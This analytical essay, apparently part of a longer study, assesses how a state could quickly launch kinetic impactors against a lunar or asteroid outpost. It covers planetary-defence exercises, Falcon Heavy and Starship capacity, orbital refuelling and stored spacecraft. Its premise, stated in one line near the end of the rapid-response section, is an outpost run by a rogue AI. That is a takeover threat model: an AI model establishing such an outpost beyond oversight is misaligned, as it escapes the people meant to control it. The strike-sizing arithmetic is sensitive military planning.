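At the 2023 Planetary Defense Conference, specialists planned missions against an invented asteroid due to hit the Earth in October 2036. In *Planetary Defense Mission Options Analysis for the 2023 PDC Hypothetical Impact Exercise*, Barbee, Chodas and colleagues (2023) found that the best path for a kinetic impactor began with a launch on 11 June 2028, about five years after authority to proceed, and ended with impact on 6 July 2030 at 11.33 km/s. One Falcon Heavy could send 6,918 kg on that path if SpaceX recovered none of its boosters.

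The push that one impact gives the asteroid is

**Δv = β × m × v / M**

where Δv is the change in the asteroid's speed, m and v are the mass and speed of the spacecraft, M is the mass of the asteroid, and β allows for the extra push from debris flying backwards. DART's results gave a β of about 3.6. Nobody knew the size of the invented asteroid precisely, so the team calculated a light case and a heavy one. In the light case, which nine in ten of the plausible asteroids would exceed in mass, it was 295 metres wide and weighed about 24 million tonnes. One impactor would change its speed by 11.6 mm/s.

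Barbee and colleagues put the minimum at five launches for this asteroid. They also state that a velocity change of 25 mm/s would be enough if the asteroid was heading for the middle of the strip of possible impact points, and by the formula three launches would supply that. They do not explain the difference, but they may have had in mind pushing the impact point across the whole width of the Earth. Five launches would supply 58 mm/s, which is enough to do that. For the heavy case, an asteroid 1,119 metres wide, they calculated 276 launches and called the number unrealistic. Neither launch count includes spares.

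One such impactor would carry as much energy as 106 tonnes of TNT, over forty times as much as DART, and would wreck any equipment it hit. An attacker would not need to move the asteroid, so one hit could be enough, but a state might still want five impactors because each rushed vehicle would have poor odds of success.

Five fully expended Falcon Heavies would use up fifteen first stages, including five new centre cores, as well as five upper stages and five fairings, the shells that protect the payload on the way up. SpaceX's best year for Falcon Heavy was 2023, when it flew five and recovered most of the side boosters. A government that ordered early could spread production over the three or more years needed to build the spacecraft. But Falcon Heavy flights have been about eight months apart on average, and at that pace four more rockets after the first would take another 32 months. If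 the first was ready after 24 months, the fifth would be ready after 56, and a salvo of spacecraft built in three years would have to wait for its rockets.

SpaceX could launch faster than its average, since Falcon Heavy has been short of customers for much of its life. The fastest demonstrated pace is the 32 days between the launches of the Roman telescope on 30 August 2026 and the spy satellite on 1 October. In ExecutiveGov's *NRO Launches NROL-97 Mission on First SpaceX Falcon Heavy* (2026), a Space Force officer said the turnaround of the side boosters was 30% quicker than the previous record. At 32-day intervals, the fifth rocket would leave a little over four months after the first.

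For the Moon, the delay would matter little, because the first vehicle would arrive on time and the others would follow at monthly intervals. For an asteroid, it could be serious. Barbee and colleagues note that orbital mechanics fixes the launch times in their plan, and a launch window to an asteroid typically lasts a few weeks. If the window lasted three weeks and SpaceX launched every 32 days, only one of the five rockets would launch in time, and the other four might have to wait years for another window. To send all five, SpaceX would have to launch every five days.

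It does roughly that with Falcon 9, averaging about one launch a week from each of its three pads in 2025. But Falcon Heavy has only ever used one pad, 39A at the Kennedy Space Center, and no one has shown that the pad, hangar and crews could handle three-core rockets at that rate. SLS, New Glenn and Long March 5 each have at most one working pad. Blue Origin is building a second pad at Cape Canaveral for a larger New Glenn, and the Space Force wants a third site for heavy launches by 2030, but neither would help a mission leaving before then.

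Before launch, technicians also have to fuel each spacecraft in a clean building, often with toxic propellant, and then seal it inside its fairing. If all five are to leave within three weeks, most have to go through these steps at the same time, and secret or nuclear payloads cannot share a hall with ordinary customers' payloads. Blue Origin's new facility for this work will also serve other companies that launch for the military, according to *Blue Origin builds launch pads at Cape Canaveral* (Forrester, 2026). The US government is a partner in building it, so officials presumably consider the present halls too small.

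Fairings limit Falcon Heavy less than they once did. The fairing on the October flight had flown at the end of July, so SpaceX can reuse one in about two months. That is still too slow to fly the same fairing twice in a single asteroid window.

A planner could avoid most of these difficulties by putting several smaller vehicles on one rocket, at the risk of losing them all together. The exercise's 6,918 kg would be enough for eleven craft as heavy as DART, with a little left for the frame holding them. For many targets, a sensible compromise might be two rockets with several craft each, which would halve the loss from one failed launch and need one month between launches instead of four.

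### When a failure grounds the rest

Launching five rockets of one type also raises the odds that at least one fails. At the 98% reliability that HAMMER's designers assumed for their rocket, nearly one five-rocket salvo in ten would lose at least one vehicle. The wait while engineers find out what went wrong may be a bigger setback than the loss itself.

That wait varies a great deal. SpaceX was launching again 15 days after a Falcon 9 upper stage failed in July 2024. Vulcan took nine months to fly again after its second nozzle failure. Long March 5 failed on its second flight in July 2017 and did not fly again for almost thirty months, until the end of December 2019. When a rocket flies twice a week, engineers have plenty of recent flights to compare and can check a repair at once, but heavy rockets fly too seldom for that. A wartime government could keep launching before engineers had explained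 the failure, but the next rocket might have the same fault.

Spreading the salvo over different rocket types would protect it, but less than the number of types suggests, because some types share parts. The first stages of Vulcan and New Glenn both use Blue Origin's BE-4 engine. When Vulcan failed in November, the first worry was an engine fault, which would have delayed New Glenn as well. Within days, ULA's finding about the fuel supply made that less likely. SLS will share Vulcan's upper stage, and Falcon Heavy shares its upper stage and much of its first stage with Falcon 9. Defense Daily's *ULA Launch Failure Sets Back U.S. Space Force's Launch Diversity Effort* notes that the Space Force had been trying to depend less on SpaceX when it lost Vulcan. For now, an American salvo would have to fly on SpaceX rockets.

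### Whether Falcon Heavy will still be there

A state that gave authority to proceed in November 2026 would finish a flyby craft in late 2029 on NASA's usual schedule, or an interceptor like HAMMER in early 2032. By then it may no longer be able to buy a Falcon Heavy.

SpaceX has stopped accepting bookings for Falcon 9 launches after the end of 2028, which *A New Era for Space Launch?* (Dominik, 2026) treats as confirmed after months of rumour. In September, executives at an industry conference in Paris privately told Foust (2026, *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9*) that it had become effectively impossible to buy a Falcon 9 for any commercial mission, although SpaceX had made no formal announcement. The company wants to move its customers to Starship, the Falcon 9's much larger successor.

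Government missions are in a better position. In its May 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public, SpaceX promised to keep Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy for "specialized missions", including astronaut flights for NASA and national-security payloads. A strike vehicle would be a national-security payload. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Is So Confident In Its New Starship Rocket* also quotes Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, as saying that Falcon will end only once Starship flies reliably several times a week. If Starship runs late, Falcon Heavy will probably last longer.

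SpaceX has stopped making some of the expendable parts of the Falcon family, including large upper stages, according to a Bloomberg story retold in Головне в Україні's *SpaceX відмовляє новим клієнтам у запусках Falcon 9*. Every Falcon flight uses up an upper stage, and flying at the 2025 rate until the end of 2028 would take several hundred. SpaceX is unlikely to have that many in storage, so perhaps the halt is only partial, or the story describes a plan as something already done. If the story is accurate, Falcon Heavy can fly only until the stored stages run out, and the government would have to buy some of them before someone else does.

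ULA stopped taking orders for the Atlas V, Vulcan's predecessor, in 2021 and has been flying the remaining rockets since. Six are left, and Boeing has them under contract for its Starliner crew capsule. The government could take one for a strike, but Starliner flies without a fairing, so ULA would have to find or build one.

HAMMER would have run into the same problem. Its designers sized it to the Delta IV Heavy, which ULA flew for the last time in April 2024. A team that started building HAMMER early in 2019 would have finished that spring, just too late to launch on the Delta. Falcon Heavy lifts more and could have replaced it, but engineers would have had to redo the analysis of vibration, interfaces and trajectories. The simplest protection is to buy the rocket and the spacecraft together on the first day and keep the rocket in storage.

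## Starship and refuelling in orbit

SpaceX wants Starship to replace Falcon Heavy. The company expects it to put about 100 tonnes into low Earth orbit and to fly again soon after each landing. But the rocket can send very little beyond low orbit unless other Starships refuel it there, and SpaceX had not tried that by the end of November 2026.

### The flight record

Starship has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy with 33 engines and an upper stage called the ship. The third version first flew on 22 May 2026. Engine trouble prevented the booster from returning under control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, then required SpaceX to investigate before flying again, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). The July flight lasted about an hour and did not reach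 orbit. The ship released 20 Starlink satellites and came down in the Indian Ocean so gently that it stayed afloat, as Fortune (2026) reported.

On 28 September a Starship reached a stable orbit for the first time and released 26 Starlink satellites. One of the ship's engines shut down on the way up, and the mission ended several hours early, according to WAM's *SpaceX’s latest Starship engine failure could affect Nasa’s Moon mission programme* (2026).

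The next flight, on 13 November, went better. The ship released 26 more satellites, circled the Earth 14 times and returned to Texas the next day, where SpaceX caught it with the launch tower's arms. SpacePolicyOnline's *SpaceX Catches a Starship* (2026) calls the ship the first spacecraft to return from orbit and be caught at its launch site. SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but a low-fuel alarm cut short its return burn, and its guidance system diverted it into the Gulf of Mexico. This appears to have been the latest flight as of early December.

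Starship has reached orbit twice. SpaceX has reused two boosters, both of the first version, but has never flown a ship twice. Elon Musk said that the ship caught in November could fly again within weeks, according to 24 Chasa's *Новият „Старшип" ще побира над 60% повече гориво, обяви Мъск*. The four flights of 2026 were about 58 days apart on average.

### Why the ship stops in low orbit

The ship burns nearly all its propellant just to reach low orbit. The rocket equation gives the change in speed that the rest can provide:

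**Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)**

Here vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass before the burn and m₁ the mass after it. Assume, as round figures, that the empty ship weighs 150 tonnes, that its exhaust leaves at 3.7 km/s, and that it arrives in orbit with 100 tonnes of payload and 30 tonnes of propellant. The result is:

**3.7 × ln(280 / 250) = 0.4 km/s**

Getting from low orbit to the Moon takes about 3.1 km/s of extra speed. Even if the ship reached low orbit with another 100 tonnes of propellant instead of a payload, it could gain only 2.3 km/s.

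The difficulty is the ship's own weight. Falcon Heavy's upper stage weighs only a few tonnes empty, but a ship that returns to Earth needs a heat shield, flaps and strong tanks, and it has to carry them to the Moon along with the payload. With the same round figures, a ship carrying 100 tonnes to the Moon would need about 330 tonnes of propellant when it left orbit.

### Filling the tanks

SpaceX plans to launch a ship fitted out as a depot and keep it in orbit. Tankers then go up one at a time, and each has to match the depot's orbit, dock with it and transfer liquid methane and oxygen. In weightlessness the liquids drift about the tank, so the ships have to accelerate gently to settle them over the outlet. Both liquids are extremely cold, so the pipes have to be chilled before the flow starts, or the first liquid through them boils. Some of the propellant in the depot also boils off between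 tanker flights. Finally, the ship making the journey launches, fills its tanks from the depot and departs.

No one has yet moved propellant between two Starships. Spacecraft have transferred ordinary propellants in orbit since 1978, and a Starship has moved several tonnes of liquid oxygen from one of its own tanks to another, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026). A transfer between ships also requires docking and moving far more propellant. SpaceX aims to try one in early 2027, launching the ship and the tanker separately. It has missed earlier dates for this test, according to Geekweek's *Starship po 15. locie. Co dalej z wielką rakietą SpaceX?*

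The number of tankers is also in dispute. NASA plans to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028, using a lander from either SpaceX or Blue Origin. On 22 October 2026 Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said the latest estimate for the SpaceX lander was "around 22 flights". Musk replied that the number would be "more like 6 to 8". Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA, had cited estimates of 10 to 20 to Congress the year before, according to *NASA Safety Panel Says a Starship Moon Landing Needs 22 Launches* (Phelan, 2026).

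NASA's managers did not settle how many refuelling launches Starship would need to reach the Moon. Jeremy Parsons, who runs the Artemis programme, said that the agency was not expecting as many as 22 and that Musk's range of six to eight was closer to SpaceX's plans. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, called that range Starship's "ultimate potential end state", according to Thomas in *Elon Musk Says Starship Needs Just 6–8 Refueling Launches to Reach Moon*. The plan is still changing. In October NASA decided that the SpaceX lander would meet the astronauts' capsule in Earth orbit and push it to the Moon, so the lander has to collect less propellant.

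Much of the disagreement over the number of flights is about how much propellant each tanker delivers. A ship that flew in 2024 held about 1,180 tonnes, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX pulls off mid-air launch pad capture of descending Super Heavy booster* (2024). If the lander needs that much in total and arrives with 30 tonnes left, 22 flights would require each tanker to deliver about 52 tonnes, and six to eight flights would require roughly 145 to 190.

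A strike vehicle would need fewer tankers than a lander, because it does not have to slow down, land or take off again. The table uses the round figures above and a payload of 100 tonnes.

| Destination | Speed to gain | Propellant on departure | Tankers at Musk's rate | Tankers at Precourt's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 3.1 km/s | 330 t | 2–3 | 6 |
| An asteroid at a C3 of 25 | 4.3 km/s | 550 t | 3–4 | 10 |
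| As far as full tanks allow, a C3 of about 80 | 6.4 km/s | 1,180 t | 6–8 | 22 |

Falcon Heavy could not reach the departure speed in the last row with such a payload, and leaving that fast could shorten a long flight considerably.

### How long the chain takes, and where it can break

Musk expects Starship to reach weekly launches in the first half of 2027 and two a week by the end of that year. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space* calculates that at two a week, launching 22 tankers and a depot would take about three months, and six tankers about three weeks. At the average pace of 2026, six tankers would take almost a year and 22 would take three and a half years.

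The true figure is probably between those two. SpaceX has told the FAA that it expects to make 10,000 launches a year, but its Texas site is currently authorised for 25, according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX sends Starship into orbit but diverts its booster*. Even at 25 a year, launching six tankers would take about three months. A second site in Florida might open in the first half of 2027.

Each launch also adds a chance of failure. Suppose that each one, with its docking and transfer, has a 98% chance of success, which is generous for a rocket that has reached orbit twice. A campaign with a depot, 22 tankers and the departing ship would then have a 62% chance of finishing without a failure. With six tankers that fill the departing ship directly, the chance would be 87%.

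Those numbers overstate the danger in one way, because SpaceX could replace a lost tanker. It would be worse if a tanker hit the depot, or if a failure grounded the fleet while the propellant already in orbit boiled away. The flight after the May mishap came nine weeks later, and a delay like that could make a strike on an asteroid miss its launch window. Planners could best protect against this by starting to fill the depot months early, though they would lose more propellant the longer it waited.

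Refuelling also creates a legal problem for a mission carrying a nuclear weapon, because the Starship has to stop in orbit, where the Outer Space Treaty bans such weapons. Launching the weapon after the depot is full would shorten the stop but not remove it.

### Carrying a departure stage instead

Starship could also carry the strike vehicle to low orbit attached to a departure stage, a smaller rocket that makes the burn out of Earth orbit. Starship would release the two together and return to Earth, so the mission would not need refuelling in orbit.

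NASA did this with the space shuttle in 1989 and 1990, when crews released the probes Magellan, Galileo and Ulysses in low orbit, each attached to solid-fuel rocket stages that sent it towards Venus or Jupiter. NASA had also wanted to carry Centaur, a more powerful stage that burns liquid hydrogen, but cancelled the plan in 1986 because it judged the stage too dangerous to fly with a crew. Starship would have no crew on a strike mission, but a hydrogen leak could still destroy the ship and its launch pad.

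HAMMER weighed 8.9 tonnes and needed a C3 of about 10. A solid-fuel stage that could give it that energy would weigh about 33 tonnes, assuming an exhaust speed of 2.9 km/s and a casing a tenth as heavy as the propellant. Together they would weigh about 42 tonnes, so by weight one Starship could lift two such pairs. If a single large solid stage and its payload made up Starship's whole 100 tonnes, the stage could send about 26 tonnes just fast enough to escape the Earth, compared with about 15 for a Falcon Heavy.

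It is less clear whether a suitable stage exists. The stage used for probes launched from the shuttle last flew in 2004. In 2024 the Californian company Impulse Space announced Helios, a stage meant to take satellites of about five tonnes from low to geostationary orbit. That takes roughly the same extra speed as reaching a C3 of 25, so a stage like this could send several craft the size of DART to an asteroid, but not a HAMMER.

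Blue Origin plans larger transfer stages. Its first crewed landing is to use three of them instead of refuelling, with four New Glenn launches in all, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA: Starship to dock with Orion in Earth orbit*. Blue Origin will build the stages from Blue Moon lander hardware. The lander had not flown by October 2026, and KSL's *The most complicated launch campaign ever* reports that an explosion in May wrecked New Glenn's pad and put the lander's first flight on hold. Putting these stages inside a Starship would also require redesigning how they are mounted and fuelled.

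Starship would also need a wider door to release a strike vehicle mounted on a rocket stage. So far it has released only flat satellites through a narrow slot, and SpaceX has not yet flown a ship with a wide door. The door and a solid-fuel stage are ordinary engineering compared with pumping hundreds of tonnes of very cold propellant between spacecraft. If a state ordered the door and the stage on the first day, they would probably be ready before the strike vehicle.

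### What cheap mass would change

Weight limits shape the design of most deep-space craft. HAMMER's designers came within 7 kg of what their rocket could lift. With a Starship and a departure stage, they could have used thick steel instead of light alloys, or bought heavy off-the-shelf industrial parts. The craft could also have carried three computers and far more steering propellant. The concept phase would be shorter, because an overweight subsystem would no longer force changes to all the others.

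Being able to launch a heavier spacecraft would probably save months rather than years, though the exact saving is hard to estimate. The slowest work on HAMMER and DART was testing and guidance, which a heavy spacecraft needs as much as a light one. Rushed missions mostly ran into trouble with software, which a higher weight limit would not fix. The LCROSS team got ahead of schedule despite a strict weight limit.

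Extra mass might help more by making up for poor aim. In simulation, HAMMER's better guidance law missed by about 200 metres, too far to hit a machine a few metres wide. A refuelled Starship could carry 100 tonnes of metal as 10,000 blocks of 10 kg. If they spread evenly over a circle 200 metres in radius, about one would land on every 13 square metres. At HAMMER's closing speed, each would strike with the energy of about 24 kg of TNT. Because the blocks could hit despite errors that would make a single impactor miss, the designers might accept a cheaper camera and less practice on the ground. They would have to develop a way to spread the blocks evenly, though, and machines buried under several metres of rock would probably survive.

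For a target on the Moon, the ship itself could be the weapon. The LCROSS mission crashed its rocket's empty upper stage into the Moon. A 150-tonne ship with 100 tonnes of cargo would hit with the energy of at least 170 tonnes of TNT, about a hundred times that of the LCROSS stage. The ship would have to keep working and steering for the several days the trip takes, but the longest Starship flight so far lasted 22.5 hours.

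Starship may help most with salvos. Five HAMMERs with their own departure stages would fit on three Starships instead of five Falcon Heavies. Solid propellant does not boil away, so the state could launch the vehicles over several months and park them in low orbit until the launch window opened. Planners would have to choose an orbit that lined up with the departure direction on the right day. Anyone tracking satellites by radar would see the vehicles waiting, and the outpost's operators would have months to prepare if they had allies or servers on Earth.

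### Whether to plan on it

By late 2029, when a flyby craft begun in December 2026 would be ready, SpaceX may well be refuelling ships routinely, or it may still be working on it. Traders on the betting site Kalshi gave NASA a 30% chance of landing astronauts by the end of 2028 and 42% by the end of 2029, according to Thomas. Failure to refuel Starship is only one of the things that could delay the landing.

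Designers who commit to Starship at the start get most of the benefits of cheap mass. A heavy steel craft built for Starship would have no other rocket to fly on if refuelling failed. A craft light enough for Falcon Heavy could switch to Starship later, but its engineers would already have done the weight-saving work that Starship was supposed to make unnecessary. For one strike vehicle, the lighter craft looks like the better choice, because Falcon Heavy can carry it and the rocket seldom delays the launch. For a salvo, Starship with departure stages is more attractive, because the ship only has to reach low orbit and release its cargo, which it has already done twice.

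A refuelled Starship that could send 100 tonnes of metal at the Moon could also deliver a large seed for an outpost, the equipment from which an off-Earth industry grows, though landing it gently would take many more tankers. If the outpost's builders sent their seed on a refuelled Starship, refuelling would already work, and the state could use it too. But a smaller seed might leave on an ordinary rocket years earlier, while the state was still waiting for the tankers.

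## Spacecraft built in advance and launched at short notice

A state can shorten the lead time by doing some of the work before it has a target. It could finish a design, stock the parts, or keep a complete strike vehicle in a warehouse or in space. Doing more beforehand means spending more on something it may never use.

An exercise at the 2021 Planetary Defense Conference illustrates how a state that has prepared nothing would fare. In the scenario, astronomers discovered an asteroid on 19 April that might hit the Earth on 20 October. *Space Mission Options for the 2021 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario* (Barbee, Benson and colleagues, 2021) concluded that nobody could realistically launch a spacecraft in that time, even a scout.

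For the sake of discussion, the team then assumed that a craft could leave two to six weeks after authority to proceed. A medium-sized commercial rocket launched on 14 June could then deliver 2,787 kg to the asteroid 98 days later, at 10.73 km/s. The impact would have the energy of about 38 tonnes of TNT, which is far too little to deflect the asteroid but plenty to wreck equipment on its surface. A real planner would not have had a spacecraft and a rocket ready to launch.

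### How much time preparation saves

Three papers estimate the time from alert to departure. *Planetary Defense Missions* (Abell and Frazier, 2021) compares several kinds of preparation. It was written for the decadal survey, in which American planetary scientists set their priorities for the next ten years. *Enabling Fast Response Missions to Near-Earth Objects (NEOs), Interstellar Objects (ISOs)* (Donitz, Bell and Brown, 2024) reports on a workshop at the Keck Institute for Space Studies in California. *Rapid Response to an Impact Threat* (Nuth, 2025) calls on space agencies to build spacecraft before they need them.

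| Ready beforehand | Abell and Frazier | Donitz and colleagues | Nuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3–5 years | Not given | 4–5 years, after preliminary design |
| Finished design | 2–3 years | 15–31 months | Several years |
| Parts in store | 1–3 years | 3–7 months | Not given |
| Complete spacecraft in storage | About 1 year | About 3 months | 3–6 months |
| Spacecraft parked in space | About 1 month | Not given | Not given |

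The Keck figures for a finished design and for stored parts are sums of the report's durations for making the parts (one to two years), assembly (one month) and testing (two to six months). They are shorter than the others partly because the workshop considered small craft, such as a 75 kg comet flyby design. An interceptor of several tonnes would probably take longer.

### A finished design

The cheapest preparation is to do the design work in advance but not build the spacecraft. A flight project spends roughly its first two years settling requirements, comparing designs and negotiating with suppliers. Phases A and B, which include this work, take about a quarter of the budget. Abell and Frazier think that a team concentrating on the slowest tasks could remove much of the schedule risk for about 10% of the budget, or about $26 million for a mission as cheap as DART. If the team also had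 contracts in place for the parts that take longest to make, assembly and testing could start one to two years after the alert instead of three to four.

A stored spacecraft design goes out of date because manufacturers stop making its parts and rocket companies retire their rockets, as ULA did with the rocket meant for HAMMER. Nuth proposes that engineers review the designs on a fixed schedule and revise them to use current parts.

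Software is probably the part most worth finishing at this stage. It takes up no warehouse space, and it was the weak point of the rushed missions. A team could spend years testing its guidance program on simulated asteroids, but would have to adapt and retest it whenever the design switched to a new computer.

### Parts in store

Makers of communications satellites reuse standard buses. Satellites built on them take 3.3 years to develop on average, about half as long as the first of their kind, and the quickest flew within two years of its contract. Even a mature product takes that long partly because suppliers make many of the parts to order. A store of tested parts would remove the wait for them.

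Storing parts separately also makes them easier to keep fresh. Donitz and colleagues suggest letting other space programmes use parts from the store and replace them, so that batteries and other perishable items don't get old. If a part failed during testing, technicians could swap it for one from the store. According to Abell and Frazier, however, a store that could supply a craft for any asteroid would need so many kinds of component that it might cost as much as several complete spacecraft. A state concerned mainly with the Moon could manage with fewer kinds.

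With nothing in storage, the US government could seize parts from other missions under the Defense Production Act, which would also let it claim priority for a rocket. Individual components would probably be usable, but whole subsystems are less likely to fit because their makers designed them for a particular spacecraft. A rushed team might have to skip the tests that would reveal the mismatch.

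### A complete spacecraft in storage

When a complete craft is already in storage, most of the remaining time is spent checking that it still works. The American weather satellite programme, GOES, keeps its spares in orbit partly because a satellite stored on the ground would need 9 to 12 months of testing and recertification before launch and three more months of checks after it. GOES satellites weigh several tonnes, so they are a better guide to the preparation time for a heavy interceptor than the Keck workshop's small craft.

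The workshop based its three-month estimate on having batches of identical craft. When the alert came, technicians would fit a battery, run the essential tests and send the craft to the launch site. If it failed a test, they would use another. Meanwhile, other teams would obtain the radio and launch licences, prepare the rocket and plan the route. The schedule leaves no time to modify the spacecraft and requires trained people immediately, so a state would have to keep a team on standby or arrange in advance to borrow one from other projects.

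The newest GOES satellites are designed for up to five years of storage on the ground, but satellites can be stored for longer. NASA put the satellite that became DSCOVR, which observes the Sun and the Earth, into storage in 2001 and launched it in 2015. NASA had to refurbish it first, so it is better evidence that a spacecraft can survive long storage than that one can launch at short notice.

The strongest argument for storage is reliability. Abell and Frazier put the success rate of NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions, an earlier attempt to build spacecraft quickly for less money, at 62%. At that rate, it would take four craft for a 95% chance of at least one success, even if their failures were independent. A stored craft could go through the full set of tests at the normal pace. While it waited, its engineers could keep looking for software faults, if they were still paid and had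 a duplicate of its electronics to test each change on. They could load the final software and the target's latest position shortly before launch.

Nuth wants four craft in storage at all times, two scouts and two interceptors, so that a launch failure would not end the mission. Engineers would replace them in turn and give the old ones to scientists. He told Aerospace America that an interceptor mission might cost $250 to $300 million and a scout about $125 million. Four craft at those prices would cost $750 to $850 million. Replacing each one every five years would cost about $150 to $170 million a year, excluding storage and staff.

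A heavy interceptor kept in storage would still need a rocket. Rockets usually take two years from order to launch, so a state with a finished HAMMER could cut its 64 months only to about 24. To launch sooner, it would have to take another customer's rocket or keep one in storage too. The Keck plan relies on contracts that would let a small craft launch ahead of other customers, which is easier to arrange when rockets are plentiful.

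### A spacecraft parked in space

A craft already in space when the alert comes needs no rocket to launch it and cannot be lost in a launch failure. ESA plans to test the idea with Comet Interceptor, a probe that will wait near the second Sun–Earth Lagrange point (L2), about 1.5 million km from the Earth on the side away from the Sun, where a craft can hold its position with little fuel. According to *The Comet Interceptor Mission*, it will typically wait up to three years for a suitable comet. *The European Space Agency’s Comet Interceptor lies in wait* explains that engineers have to fix the design without knowing the target or the angle of approach.

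Designers would also have to give a strike vehicle more propellant, power and radio range than most targets require. Donitz and colleagues estimate that a small craft leaving a waiting orbit would need to change its speed by 500 to 1,000 m/s, and by more for difficult targets. At an exhaust speed of 3.1 km/s, typical of propellants that can be stored for years, a change of 1,000 m/s uses over a quarter of the craft's mass.

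Even that might not be enough. The flight in the 2021 exercise still had a speed of 5.3 km/s after escaping the Earth's gravity (a C3 of about 28 km²/s²). A craft at L2 would have to gain most of that speed with its own engine. If it first fell back towards the Earth and fired its engine during a low pass, it would need a burn of only about 1.2 km/s, because it would already be moving fast. However, the fall would take a month or more, and the craft would have to pass the Earth at the right time to reach its target.

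The Keck workshop considered keeping about ten spacecraft on paths that return to Earth at different times. One would pass Earth every few weeks, and a small course correction beforehand would let Earth's gravity redirect it towards a target. The craft could visit harmless asteroids while they waited, which would give their operators practice.

Controllers still have to check on parked craft, correct their orbits and update their software, using antennas that other deep-space missions also need. More automation would reduce this work, but nobody can replace an ageing battery or thruster on a parked craft. GOES-14 waited in orbit for about three years before it replaced a failed satellite, and the newer GOES satellites are built to wait for up to five. Abell and Frazier would replace the whole parked force every several years and use the old craft for practice attacks. They consider parking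 the best option if long-term funding is steady.

In *Rapid-Response Reconnaissance Architecture Design for Planetary Defense with Nested Trajectory Optimization*, Wilmer, Atchison and Holzinger (2026) simulated scouting flights to a large set of invented asteroids and found that launching from the Earth was most cost-effective. One craft launched from the Earth could reach 99.9% of the asteroids, and adding one craft parked in space covered the rest.

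All these studies assume an asteroid that threatens the Earth. Such an asteroid has to cross the Earth's orbit, so it comes within fairly easy reach. An outpost could be on an asteroid that never comes near the Earth, and a force parked in space for planetary defence might be unable to reach it, while a craft stored on the ground could still use the full power of a large rocket. A state that respects the Outer Space Treaty's ban on stationing nuclear weapons in space also could not include a nuclear device in a parked force.

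### Proposals without a budget

Chabot's *A Mission to Demonstrate Rapid-Response Flyby Reconnaissance for Planetary Defense* quotes the decadal survey's recommendation that the next demonstration after DART and NASA's asteroid-hunting telescope be a rapid-response flyby of an asteroid 50 to 100 metres wide. The Keck workshop agreed, and wanted the test to establish a lasting capability with more than one spacecraft.

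In May 2026 the Colorado company Advanced Space (2026) announced that its own study had found such a mission feasible "within weeks to months of callup". The study used the asteroid 2024 YR4 as its main example and concluded that the system could handle more than 90% of potentially threatening near-Earth objects. The source is a company press release, and its timeline appears to start when an already prepared system is called up, so it does not contradict the finding of the 2021 exercise.

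The proposed craft is also a scout. The company expects to steer it to within 25 km of its target at a flyby speed of 12 km/s, which is close enough for its camera. A strike vehicle would need to be several hundred times more accurate to hit a 50-metre asteroid, and more accurate still to hit a machine on it. It would need onboard guidance like DART's, preferably tested at higher speeds.

Donitz and colleagues see organisation and funding as bigger obstacles than technology. They compare stored craft to a single purchase and parked craft to a subscription. Real asteroid threats may come only about once a century, so a government might pay for several generations of parked craft and never use one. Nuth answers that building owners pay for sprinklers even though few buildings burn. The analogy is harder to apply to an outpost run by a rogue AI, because there is no record of past cases from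 which to estimate the risk.

### Victus Nox

The US Space Force practised the last few days before a launch in its Victus Nox exercise of September 2023. An alert gave the team 60 hours to move a satellite to Vandenberg in California, fuel it and attach it to the rocket's payload adapter, according to Exterra JSC's *VICTUS NOX Mission will Come at a Moment's Notice*. A separate launch order then specified the final orbit, and the rocket company, Firefly Aerospace, had 24 hours to update the trajectory and get ready.

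Shaw's *Space Systems Command Successfully Launches VICTUS NOX for U.S Space Force* reports that the crew enclosed the satellite in the rocket's nose, mounted it and finished all other preparations within that time. The rocket lifted off 27 hours after the order, at the first available launch window. The satellite was ready for work 37 hours after reaching orbit, against a goal of 48, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF successfully concludes VICTUS NOX Tactically Responsive Space mission*. The previous record for a launch of this kind was 21 days, according to New Space Economy's *Responsive Launch and the Space Force's On-Demand Requirement* (2026).

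Days after the launch, a Space Force official said the service was on track to have a working capability in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *VICTUS NOX Success Supports 2026 Goal For Tactically Responsive Space Operations*. By March 2026 the programme was moving from demonstrations towards operational missions, and one successor, Victus Sol, was to carry an operational payload, but New Space Economy still described a standing 24-hour capability as a target. In June the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was exploring technology to build on the programme (Easley, 2026, *DARPA exploring tech for tactically responsive space operations*).

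When the 27 hours began, the companies had been under contract for about a year, and the satellite and rocket were already built. Firefly's rocket can put only about a tonne into low orbit. If most of that tonne were a solid-fuel stage, about 210 kg, roughly a fortieth of HAMMER's mass, could leave for an asteroid at a C3 of 10. Launch windows for an asteroid also come far less often than those for low orbit, so a launch crew ready in a day might have to wait months or years for one.

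An attacker could still learn from Victus Nox. At HAMMER's closing speed, 210 kg would hit with the energy of about half a tonne of TNT, enough to destroy a machine in a direct hit. The Keck design is for a much lighter deep-space craft, though it would fly past its target rather than hit it. Victus Nox also showed that a crew can load a new trajectory within a day if everyone has agreed on the procedure beforehand, whereas DART's exchanges with the rocket company took many months.

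### Interceptors based in orbit

A missile shield in space could give the United States a ready supply of interceptors. President Trump ordered work on one in January 2025, and the Space Force awarded its first prototype contracts for space-based interceptors that November, but these contracts do not provide a stock of vehicles that planners could use for a strike.

If the programme does lead to production, the interceptors would be better suited to a strike on the Moon than their purpose suggests. An interceptor in low orbit has only minutes to reach a missile while the missile's engines are burning, so designers usually give it an engine that can change its speed by several kilometres per second, roughly what it takes to leave low orbit for the Moon. A 50 kg vehicle hitting the Moon at 2.4 km/s would release about as much energy as 34 kg of TNT.

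The rest of the vehicle would need a great deal of work. Its sensor detects hot rocket exhaust, and its batteries may need to last only minutes once it fires. A flight to the Moon takes days, and the target there would be small and cold. An asteroid mission would require months of flight, a longer-range radio and probably another rocket stage. Clementine's missile-defence sensors worked at the Moon, but the spacecraft never reached an asteroid.

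The interceptors' parts might be more useful than the complete interceptors. Replacing a large constellation every few years would keep small thrusters, seekers and computers in steady production. A strike programme could draw on that supply, and the missile-defence budget would pay for renewing it. The Keck report envisages a similar arrangement, in which other space programmes share a store of parts.

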